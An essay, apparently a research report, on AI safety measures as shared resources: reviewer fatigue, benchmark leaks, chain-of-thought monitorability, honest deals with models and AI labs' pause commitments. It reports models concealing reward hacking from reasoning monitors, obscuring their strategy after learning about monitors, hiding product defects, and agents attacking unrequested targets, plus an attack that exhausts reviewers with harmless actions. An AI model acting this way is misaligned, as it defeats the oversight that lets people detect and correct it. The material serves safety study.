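| Clear boundaries | Projects on GitHub can accept requests from known contributors only | Every contributor states which AI tools they used and how they checked the result |
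| Rules that suit local conditions | Curl now demands more before it calls a flaw a vulnerability | Projects ask for more evidence whenever reviewers are short of time |
| Users help to make the rules | Linux developers discussed their rules on a public mailing list | Contributors and reviewers jointly decide what evidence to require |
| Observing what users do | Software automatically tests proposed changes | Software also confirms that a new test fails on the old, faulty code |
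| Penalties that grow with the offence | Limits on open requests, and outright bans | Reviewers first return poor work, then limit the contributor, then withdraw rights |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Anyone can contest curl's severity ratings | Contributors explain a disputed change and can appeal to a named maintainer |
| Freedom to make rules | Curl closed to vulnerability reports for a month | Companies require their staff to follow each project's rules |
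| Layers of governance | GitHub's limits can cover all of an organisation's projects | Software foundations compare the burden of review across projects |

Projects have mostly tried measures that a maintainer or website can impose alone, and the untried ones tend to need cooperation from contributors or their employers. Projects are also less free to make their own rules than they appear. Curl helps to run the vulnerability catalogue, whose rules require an answer to some critical reports within 72 hours. The project still took July off and left emergencies to the organisation above it.

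Growing penalties are the hardest principle to apply. They work on people who expect to come back, and most people who report to a project like curl have never reported to it before. A newcomer who sends one bad report and leaves loses nothing from a warning. The trigger strategies in the repeated games fail here for the same reason. Both have a better chance with AI companies that scan many projects, since everyone knows who those companies are and they will need the maintainers' cooperation again.

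Nobody has yet measured whether Ostrom's principles reduce the burden on software reviewers. Baltes and colleagues recommend that projects record review time and later defects before and after they change their rules, which would allow a fair comparison.

### A quota of two papers a month

The website arXiv provides a test of a simpler rule. Researchers use it to share *preprints*, papers that have not yet gone through a journal's review. Volunteer moderators check that each paper is suitable. There are between 150 and 300 of them, according to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026). In September 2026 they received 40,363 papers, almost twice as many as two years earlier.

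From 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Rejected papers count too, because they also take up moderators' time. A paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it. According to the news outlet The Insider, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the site's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors sent many poor papers and took up a disproportionate amount of time.

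Submissions still rose 4% in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They had been growing by about 3% a month on average over the previous two years, so there is no obvious sign that the cap slowed them.

The cap may have reduced submissions from heavy users even if the total rose. Suppose that in one month 35,000 people submit one paper each and another 1,000 submit five each, for a total of 40,000. A cap of two papers per person cuts the heavy users' submissions by 60%, from 5,000 to 2,000. If 5,000 new people then submit one paper each, the total rises to 42,000. Moderators could still be better off if the papers removed by the cap were the ones that took the most time.

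The total also doesn't show whether people got around the rule. Five co-authors who take turns uploading can submit ten papers a month without breaking it. To tell these possibilities apart, arXiv would need to publish how many people submitted papers, how many each person submitted, and how much time moderators spent. Several months of figures would also help, since the number of papers may vary with the academic year.

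The case does confirm that an individual cap does not limit total use, as with the six deployers who all kept to 18 reports. A monthly total for the whole site would limit it, but would penalise careful researchers when new users joined. Among AI deployers, an individual cap makes more sense for the few developers of leading models than for the millions of people who use those models.

### Tired reviewers and missing successors

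When nobody limits how many requests come in, reviewers may keep up only by checking less carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this for an AI agent whose riskier actions need a person's approval. The simulated reviewer judges the first 25 actions perfectly. Each further check reduces the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%, so after 45 checks the reviewer mistakenly approves 40% of dangerous actions.

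A program scored 125 actions for risk and selected which ones to send to a reviewer. When it sent the riskiest 64%, 42% of the dangerous actions got through because either the program or the reviewer missed them. When it sent everything, 57% got through, so beyond a certain point, asking for more human approval made the system less safe.

An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the program sent 88% of harmless actions for approval, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent only 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

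These figures depend on a rate of fatigue that Turan assumed rather than measured in real people. About two thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, far more than most reviewers would see. The simulation is better evidence that there is a limit to how much review helps than of where that limit lies. If several deployers shared the same reviewers, unnecessary requests from one would also make the reviewers more likely to make mistakes on requests from the others. Even a deployer that asks for human approval out of caution could therefore weaken the safeguard.

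Rest can relieve reviewers' fatigue, but those who retire have to be replaced. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, argues that companies are using up the future supply of experts. A company that replaces its entry-level staff with AI keeps the entire saving but bears only a small part of the loss to the profession, because it can still hire experienced people whom other companies have trained. If every company does this, there will eventually be nobody left to hire. Higher salaries would move the remaining experts between companies without creating new ones.

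Catalini and colleagues' economic model includes a similar mechanism. Lovett adds that companies may not notice the decline in time, because existing experts keep checking AI output competently for years. The safeguard therefore appears healthy while the supply of successors shrinks.

Lovett calls this a prediction. Experiments have found that people who perform better with AI may lose the advantage when they work without it, and early data from highly exposed occupations show fewer entry-level jobs. Neither finding proves that any profession is running out of experts. The argument applies mainly to professions where people learn on the job and AI can do the beginners' work, and it depends on AI continuing to need human checks.

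### Tests that models have already seen

Test questions can get into a model's training data by accident. Researchers publish the questions so that others can check their results. People then copy the questions and answers into web pages and code repositories, which developers collect to train new models. Such leaks are especially damaging for safety tests, because a model that has learned to refuse the exact requests in the test may still comply with a dangerous request that is worded differently.

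One common defence is a *canary string*, a long random code that test creators put in their files. They ask developers to search their training data for the code and leave out any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from 2022, made the method widely known. The method takes developers little effort, but it fails if somebody copies the questions without the code.

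The evidence on compliance is patchy. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered the training data, and it excluded the test from its results. Users have also reported getting models from more than one company to recite the BIG-bench code. This suggests that the filters missed some documents containing the code, but those documents may not have included test questions, since web pages about canary strings also quote it. Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has honoured the request. Canary strings therefore depend on voluntary restraint, with no penalty for companies that ignore them.

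Researchers can check whether a published test has leaked by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing models' scores on the two sets. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with more than a thousand school mathematics problems modelled on a popular test. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets. A leak can so inflate some scores a good deal and leave others almost unchanged, which makes published scores hard to compare even when most developers are careful.

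### A ranking that rivals share

Rivals can also make a test less reliable without training on its answers. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking based on votes by users, who ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

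Choosing the best of several results raises a score even if the versions tested are equally good. If chance makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points above its true level on average. A company gains on its rivals if it alone does this, but if they all do it, the gains largely cancel out and the published scores become a less reliable guide to which model is better.

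Singh and colleagues also found that the votes and questions, which are useful for training, were unevenly distributed. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with publicly available weights received less than 30% between them. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training more than doubled its success on a test with similar questions. Users benefit if the model has become better at what they want, but it may only have learned what wins votes in the Arena.

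The ranking's operators disputed parts of the analysis and replied that any developer was free to submit more models for testing. That reply addresses the complaint about fairness better than the one about overuse, since the scores would become less informative if every developer submitted more models. In April 2025, the operators also promised stricter rules after a high-ranking Llama 4 entry turned out to be a version tuned for conversation rather than the model Meta had released.

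A keeper can protect a test by not publishing its questions. But deployers must then trust the keeper, and a developer may still see the questions when the keeper runs them on the developer's own computers. The keeper can instead replace the questions regularly. For advanced models, this takes experts who can write hard problems and check the answers, and many of them are already short of time.

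## Readable reasoning and honest statements to AI systems

Many organisations can exhaust the same reviewers or spoil the same published test. A model's written reasoning is a safeguard that outsiders find harder to weaken, because the company that trains the model largely controls that reasoning. But competition gives each company reasons to weaken this safeguard, and some of the damage is accidental. Companies also rely on models believing what people tell them, and they risk losing that trust when they test models with invented offers.

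### Why written reasoning works as a safeguard

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a chain of thought is worth reading. A reasoning model learns by trial and error to write out long reasoning before it answers. If the developer rewards only the final answer, training puts little pressure on the reasoning to look good. The model may then write things there that training has taught it to keep out of its answers, such as a plan to cheat.

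The design of the models also helps keep their reasoning in the text. Nearly all leading models are *Transformers*, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text they produce. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow has to go through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. On hard enough tasks, the model has to write down some of its reasoning. On easier tasks, it may write out its reasoning without needing to, and that behavior is easier to lose.

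In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had another model read o3-mini's reasoning as it worked on programming tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). This could catch far more cheating than watching only o3-mini's actions and outputs, even when the monitor was the weaker GPT-4o. Models that cheat often reveal it in their reasoning with phrases such as "Let's hack".

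Developers can lose this advantage in several ways. Korbak and colleagues warn that reasoning may drift away from ordinary English as companies expand training that rewards only the answer, not readable reasoning. A developer may also shape the reasoning directly, for example by rewarding shorter text, which costs less to generate. Training a model to give pleasing answers can change its reasoning too, since the same parts of the model produce both. New designs might also let models reason in long lists of numbers instead of text.

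### The norm and its exceptions

This research led to a norm that developers should not reward or penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The main reason is Baker and colleagues' finding that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning can learn to keep misbehaving but stop writing about it.

Korbak and colleagues want a more flexible approach than a ban, in which developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. A developer might return to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to read during training. But it might also accept slightly less readable reasoning if the model behaved much better. Korbak and colleagues warn that a firm promise to preserve reasoning in its present form could rule out such improvements.

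Their co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, writing as individuals. Google has since adopted a version of the norm in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name. Google writes in the passage, which the blogger thezvi quotes in a commentary also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, and it urges the rest of the industry to preserve transparent reasoning. OpenAI measures how well its models can control their own reasoning and considers a high score undesirable, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

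The leading developers therefore share at least the concern behind the norm. A norm of restraint also requires each developer to believe the others are holding back, and Google's appeal to its rivals suggests it doesn't assume they are. Developers can't easily check this because they don't see each other's training.

### Signs of wear

Google has broken the norm by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) also affected the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the reasoning came to contain 61% fewer words associated with reward hacking during the run, but signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the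 model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose these signs track real shortcuts, and the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 on the same number of tasks at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to 459, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 888 to 801. Cheating would have risen by a quarter, but anyone counting suspicious words would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half.

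This small run didn't contribute to any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change.

Reasoning can also become misleading when nobody trains on it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) rewarded models only for their outputs, but for the wrong outputs. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but they rewarded answers that exceeded it. Some answers were three times too long, although the models' reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit. Across three tasks and three models, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the faulty reward. Developers can't check every reward perfectly, so a company could follow the norm and still have this problem.

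General progress in AI may be an even bigger cause. Korbak and colleagues warn that as models become capable of more complex reasoning without writing it down, fewer tasks will force them to write anything. This ability may come partly from better *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. If so, a developer can't avoid the loss just by leaving the reasoning alone, and might have to accept a less capable model.

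*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, examined how oversight might weaken. AISI's later tests, reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than expected. For example, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), earlier models could solve mathematics problems that take a strong student up to about 6 minutes without writing any steps, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take about 40 minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

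Models have also become better at changing their reasoning on request. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study in which none of 13 models managed this in more than about 15% of cases. Astra did so in most cases in one of OpenAI's tests, according to Financial Express. Such tests measure what a model can do when told to, not how often it hides its reasoning in ordinary use. Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, according to Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*. OpenAI says it didn't intend this and disputes a press report linking the change to a new technique for improving performance.

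Much of this wear happens without anyone breaking the norm. Companies could end up like the six deployers in the earlier example, who all kept to 18 reports a week and still overloaded their reviewers.

### Training readability back

Other work from 2026 suggests that developers can repair some of the damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that helps to predict its output. For each prompt, the model produces several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an answer. The method then compares how likely an answer is after its own reasoning with how likely it is on average after all of them:

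reward = log(probability after its own reasoning) − log(average probability after all the reasoning)

Suppose there are four pieces of reasoning, each with its own answer. One answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 20%, 10% and 10% after the others. The average is 30%, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the reasoning is so vague that the answer has a probability of 30% after all four, the reward is zero. The actual method also adjusts for the length of the answer, concentrates on the least informative reasoning and limits how much the model can change the answers it gives after a particular piece of reasoning. This limit makes it harder for the model to invent a private code.

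Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways.

| Cause of the damage | What the researchers measured | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for shorter reasoning | Share of lost monitorability regained on science questions | 0% | 56% |
| Training against a monitor | Cheating programs that a monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
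| Documents about monitoring | Deceptive answers that a monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The first model kept 80% of the savings from its shorter reasoning, but on contest mathematics it regained only 24% of the lost monitorability. The second model also cheated in fewer of its programs, 27% compared with 86% before. The share of all programs containing cheating that the monitor missed therefore fell from about 85% to about 17%.

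Yan and Hewitt tried a different remedy for faulty rewards. They had a language model look at outputs that had earned different rewards and describe what it guessed the reward favoured. They added this description to the prompt during training. The trained models then discussed the real reward in their reasoning. The method improved monitorability by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

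These results are promising, but the researchers caused the damage themselves, mostly in fairly small models. Nobody knows yet whether the repairs would work on damage that arises naturally in stronger models, or whether they would survive further training. The repairs can only strengthen a model's habit of writing things down, not restore its need to do so once it has learned to do without.

Repair also complicates the norm, because the method of Anwar and colleagues rewards the model for what it writes in its reasoning, and a strict ban on such rewards would forbid it. A better rule might forbid only rewarding reasoning for looking harmless or for getting past a monitor. But that would be harder to enforce, since an inspector would have to find out what each reward was for as well as whether it affected the reasoning.

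### Whether there is a shared pool

Readable reasoning probably isn't a commons, because a company that trains on its model's reasoning mainly damages its own ability to monitor that model. The public may suffer if the model then causes harm, but this is the ordinary problem of a company that doesn't pay for all the damage it does. The usual remedies are liability and safety rules, which work even if no other company joins in.

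The case for a commons is that the companies compete for the same customers, so the disadvantage of staying readable depends on what rivals do. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe this as a coordination problem in which everyone might benefit from preserving readable designs, but each developer fears that rivals will outcompete it.

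Suppose readable reasoning costs a developer 10 a year because its models are slower and more expensive. Abandoning readability would save that 10 and, if rivals stay readable, bring in 1 in extra sales. If rivals have abandoned it, staying readable loses the developer 5 in sales. A developer that gains more than 15 a year from monitoring its own models will then keep them readable whatever its rivals do. One that gains less than 11 will abandon readability whatever they do, unless somebody punishes it. One that gains between 11 and 15 will stay readable if it expects its rivals to, so a restraint norm can decide the outcome. This middle range exists only because a developer loses more sales by staying readable when its rivals don't than it gains by abandoning readability when they stay readable.

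Companies might also damage each other's models through training data. Anwar and colleagues recount that Haskins and co-authors first taught a model to conceal product defects from customers. They then trained it on invented documents about a monitor that would have the model shut down if it detected reasoning about this concealment. None of the documents contained an example of hidden reasoning, but the model learned to keep denying the defects while making its strategy harder to read.

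Documents about monitoring are also common on the public internet, where every developer collects training data. If they had the same effect, any company or researcher that published details of a monitor could make other companies' models harder to monitor. But scattered web pages would probably have a much weaker effect, because this model already had something to hide and the researchers wrote their documents for the experiment.

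Readability is therefore best seen as an asset that belongs to each developer and that a shared norm makes easier to keep. A breach is less serious than it is with reviewers, because a developer whose rival trains on reasoning can still read its own models' reasoning, whereas nobody can use reviewers who have quit. A trigger strategy would also make little sense, because a developer that retaliated by training on its own models' reasoning would mostly harm itself.

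The thousands of businesses that build on these models depend on readable reasoning that only the developer can protect. Most of them do nothing to make it less readable, and their influence comes from choosing which models to buy.

### Agreements and disclosure

In a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney and colleagues consider three ways to coordinate: voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. Which is needed depends on how the *monitorability tax*, everything a developer gives up to keep its models monitorable, compares with the benefit to society. If the tax is small, a voluntary agreement may be enough. If it is large, companies have more to gain from breaking a promise, and governments may worry that strict rules at home would help developers abroad.

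The proposal mainly covers designs that no longer reason in human language. An agreement on these would be easier to enforce than a rule about rewards, because adopting a new design is a major decision, whereas even the company responsible can miss a stray reward. But a temporary agreement could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities if companies held back from a much cheaper design for years and then all adopted it at once.

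Delaney and colleagues also recommend steps that would be useful whatever the tax turns out to be. Developers would test monitorability and publish the results, governments would prepare ways to verify compliance, and outside researchers would look for ways to monitor new designs in case the effort to preserve the old ones fails.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes that developers publish four indicators. Two measure how natural a model's reasoning is and how faithfully it reflects what leads to the answer. The other two measure how well monitors detect misbehaviour and how much they benefit from access to the reasoning. The paper also proposes that developers let outsiders examine their models' reasoning. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none reported all four indicators,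 but each indicator had been reported by at least one of them, so publishing the full set seems practical.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shows why regular measurement matters. Cheng reports that it was better at controlling its reasoning than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test didn't exist yet.

Disclosure would help less with enforcement. A drop in a model's score might mean that its developer trained on the reasoning, or only that the model became more capable. Rivals could mistake progress for a breach, and such false alarms can end a norm even when every developer is following it. Bad publicity may also discourage candour. OpenAI's figures on Astra led to headlines about models that are harder to watch, which a company that published nothing would have avoided. If buyers or regulators begin to reward high scores, developers may train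 their models to score well, and reasoning that looks readable would then be weaker evidence of what a model is doing.

Outside standards could address some of this by requiring every developer to run the same tests. According to Digi24, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had discussed possible standards with outside organisations, but he didn't describe them.

### Offers that a model could believe

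A company can try to find out what a model is trying to do by reading its reasoning, or by asking it and offering something in return for an honest answer. In an essay for Redwood Research, Lukas Finnveden lists deals that a company might want to make with a model whose goals differ from the company's. The company could pay the model to reveal its goals, try its best on tests of its abilities, or help with safety research. Such deals can work only if the model expects the company to pay.

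Finnveden would not ban all lying to models. Developers may want to train a model on false information about weapons, mislead it about security measures or give it fake opportunities to misbehave. They could get most of the benefit by telling the model that some of what it has read on such subjects is false, without saying which parts, so that it is uncertain but not deceived. Research on how models behave in invented situations is the harder case, because some of these situations may resemble a genuine offer.

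He proposes that companies rule out deception about deals, reserve a fixed phrase for true statements, promise to compensate models harmed by helping the company, or combine these approaches. Compensation would let companies continue deceptive experiments. A company would save its models and the records of each experiment, then later make up for any loss a model had suffered because it believed something false. However, no company could compensate a model for giving up a good chance of taking over the world.

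Finnveden also applies the first proposal to earlier experiments. One, from research on "sleeper agents", gave a model something much like a real offer, but nobody followed through when the model confessed, so he advises against repeating it. In another, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt offered Anthropic's Claude a deal to reveal its disagreement with its training. He kept the main promises, but the prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trained its models. Finnveden suggests that future offers say plainly which promises the model can rely on and admit that other information may be wrong.

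The draft policy from Forethought turns these ideas into rules for an imaginary AI company. The company marks certain statements with *honesty tags* and promises never to intentionally put a false statement between them, with two exceptions. False statements may appear between tags in pretraining data, so that the model can learn from real public discussion of the policy. The company may also test some models with false tagged statements if it has trained them not to trust the tags. Only designated staff may use the tags, and the company logs every use. A compliance officer checks the log each quarter and publishes a report. Employees may expose violations without punishment.

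The policy also covers models that don't know about it, such as models a researcher has convinced that they are human or belong to another company. The company may still experiment on these models, but it may not make them deceptive offers of cooperation. This rules out some useful research, and Forethought is unsure whether it has set the right limit.

The draft could conflict with the norm on readable reasoning. It calls for models to consider the policy in their chain of thought when somebody offers them a deal, and suggests using training or standing instructions to achieve this. A developer that rewarded the model for mentioning the policy in its chain of thought would be training on the reasoning. Standing instructions avoid this, though Forethought warns that they could distract the model from its ordinary work.

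### When lying is cheaper

One objection to honesty is that a fake offer may get the same confession as a real one without the company having to pay. The model can't sue because, as Forethought points out, no law protects AI systems from fraud. A company trying to prevent a disaster may also feel it should use every available method, including dishonest ones.

Redwood Research's essay replies that developers lose little by being honest about deals, because they can still use deception to look for bad behaviour, such as by staging fake opportunities to seize power. If these tests find nothing, either the model is safe or the deception isn't working. If the deception isn't working, fake offers are likely to fail too, so the company would do better to try something different, such as an honest offer. Finnveden also argues on moral grounds that people shouldn't exploit a model's willingness to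 trust them.

The reply is persuasive for a company that expects to need its models' trust later, but weaker for a single experiment, where a fake offer might reveal something a staged opportunity would not. The researcher gets that result immediately, while the loss of trust comes later and may harm someone else. If models don't distinguish between companies, deception has the same structure as the five-deployer game.

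Suppose a model accepts an offer only if it estimates the chance of payment at above 20%. One company makes one real offer for every three fake ones, so a model with this information estimates the chance at 25% and accepts. A second company then makes only fake offers, two for every real offer from the first, so only one offer in six is real. If the model can't tell the companies apart, its estimate falls to about 17% and it rejects every offer, including the first company's real ones.

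Models don't usually remember earlier tests, so they would learn of a company's reputation for lying mainly through their training data. Old accounts of deception would stay online even after companies stopped lying, so trust might recover slowly. Deception could also make offers from outsiders less credible. Finnveden therefore wants companies to avoid testing models with fake offers that appear to come from well-meaning third parties, such as people who want to give a model something it values.

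Honesty tags could make credibility less of a commons by keeping each company's reputation separate. A model that recognised its own developer's tags could trust them whatever other companies did. Forethought's draft also provides for some cooperation between companies. If other major organisations adopted the policy and shared their tags, the company would remove those tags, as well as its own, from what outside users send to its models. Users then couldn't use another organisation's tags to make a lie credible.

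Nobody has measured whether one company's lies make models distrust other companies. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same data, except that one copy's data also includes accounts of a company breaking its promises to AI systems. They would then make both copies the same genuine offer from a different company and compare how often each accepts. If both accepted equally often, companies could treat honesty towards their own models as a decision that doesn't affect other companies.

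## AI companies' promises to hold back

A model that receives an offer must judge whether the company will keep its word, and competing companies must judge the same about each other. Since 2023, leading AI developers have published promises to hold back if their models become too dangerous. In autumn 2026, the heads of four of these developers agreed that AI development should slow down.

Most of these promises limit how fast a company builds or releases AI, rather than uses that erode a shared safeguard. The two are connected because faster development leaves testers less time with each model and everyone else less time to fix the weaknesses that new models can exploit. The promises are also evidence from real competitors with a great deal of money at stake, rather than from students or simulated farms. They are weaker evidence about the thousands of businesses that use these companies'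 models.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. In Anthropic's words, quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

Anthropic's original policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

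OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025 that lets it adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. The clause drew criticism, according to Fortune (2025).

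Such a clause can work as a conditional promise, much like a trigger strategy. It gives rivals a reason to hold back too, and the company doesn't have to hold back alone. But the clause can also give the company permission to do what it already wanted to do. One careless rival is enough to release the company from its promise, and the company decides for itself whether there is one. If each of 11 rivals independently has a 90% chance of keeping adequate safeguards, the chance that all of them do is only 31%.

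OpenAI's conditions make its clause more like a promise. The company would have to announce publicly that it had used the clause, so rivals and critics would know, and it would have to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the worst competitor. However, OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

Carrying out the threat behind these clauses would also hurt the wrong people. A company that relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival does not hurt that rival much, except by competing harder, and the public bears most of the added risk. Retaliation had the same flaw among the deployers that shared a team of reviewers.

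OpenAI has since begun to rewrite the whole framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced this in August, after concluding that its upcoming Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models.

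### How Anthropic reversed its default

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to the policy, this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely, so Anthropic weakened its promise in anticipation. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

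Anthropic kept the protections it already had. It still promises to maintain its existing filters and security controls against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. The change affects its commitments for future models, especially those able to replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The table compares the commitments for such models.

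| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Policy from October 2024 | Policy in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | Keep the required safeguards or pause | Show that catastrophic risk is contained, delaying if necessary while the lead lasts |
| All that have one, or soon will, have strong safeguards | Keep the required safeguards or pause | Match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
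| One of them lacks strong safeguards | May lower its own | No required delay |
| Too little evidence to tell | Keep the required safeguards or pause | No required delay |

The last row may matter most, because developers can't see each other's training. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to decide which situation it is in. When that happens, the new policy favours carrying on, whereas the old one favoured caution. Anthropic (2026) made clear in April, however, that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

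Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safety measure if the measure is clearly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival. This could help cheap safeguards spread, but it doesn't cover expensive ones, where companies most need a norm of restraint.

Critics saw the new policy as a broken promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider such commitments worthless and ask why anyone else should make one if Anthropic can't keep its own. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment the company wouldn't follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a danger threshold, because admitting it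 could trigger very burdensome measures.

They acknowledge a weakness in their defence. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and it might have pushed governments to act. If the company called the risk unacceptable in a report while still selling the model, the effect would be much smaller.

The old promise had some effect in the 29 months it lasted. Under it, Anthropic developed its current protections against weapons misuse, which took considerable effort. Outsiders now have a harder time checking what the company does, because Anthropic sets most of its own safety goals, grades its own progress and decides what to remove from its public reports. Outside experts review some reports, and a separate outside review checks each year whether the company followed its procedures.

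Even changes to the published text can escape notice. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the next tier of safeguards before it built models that needed the current one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that this promise was gone by May 2025. Anthropic replied that it had changed its standards in October 2024 and that the policy still defined the next danger thresholds. Anthropic had shown the change in a marked-up document but did not point it out in the main list of revisions.

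Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. The law limits how much they can weaken them, because California, New York and the European Union have built parts of these voluntary frameworks into rules that companies can't revise themselves. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI 2026).

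### Nine hours in September

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and during the break-in at Hugging Face, a large group of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

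*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, endorsed a slower pace within an hour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed an hour and a half later, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, did so that evening. All four had endorsed it within nine hours.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed different things. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Hassabis approved of the direction and said that the details needed work. A company could follow Musk's version while its own staff used ever stronger models. That would not address Amodei's main concern, which was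 AI that builds better AI.

The most concrete promise was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whatever other companies did. The evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops, so they could check how the company trained its models as well as test the finished product. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Conditional promises are weak because companies have to guess whether their rivals are holding back, and evaluators with this access could help confirm it.

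Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). By then, a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. But the company still grants this access voluntarily. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research institute, told the Los Angeles Times that it is "company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish their commitments (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Evaluators may hesitate to report an embarrassing finding if the company can revoke their access.

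Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. On 28 September, OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Neither act shows whether the companies were following a norm, because Amodei had not asked anyone to stop releasing models and OpenAI had its own reasons to withhold a model that might misbehave.

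### What stood in the way

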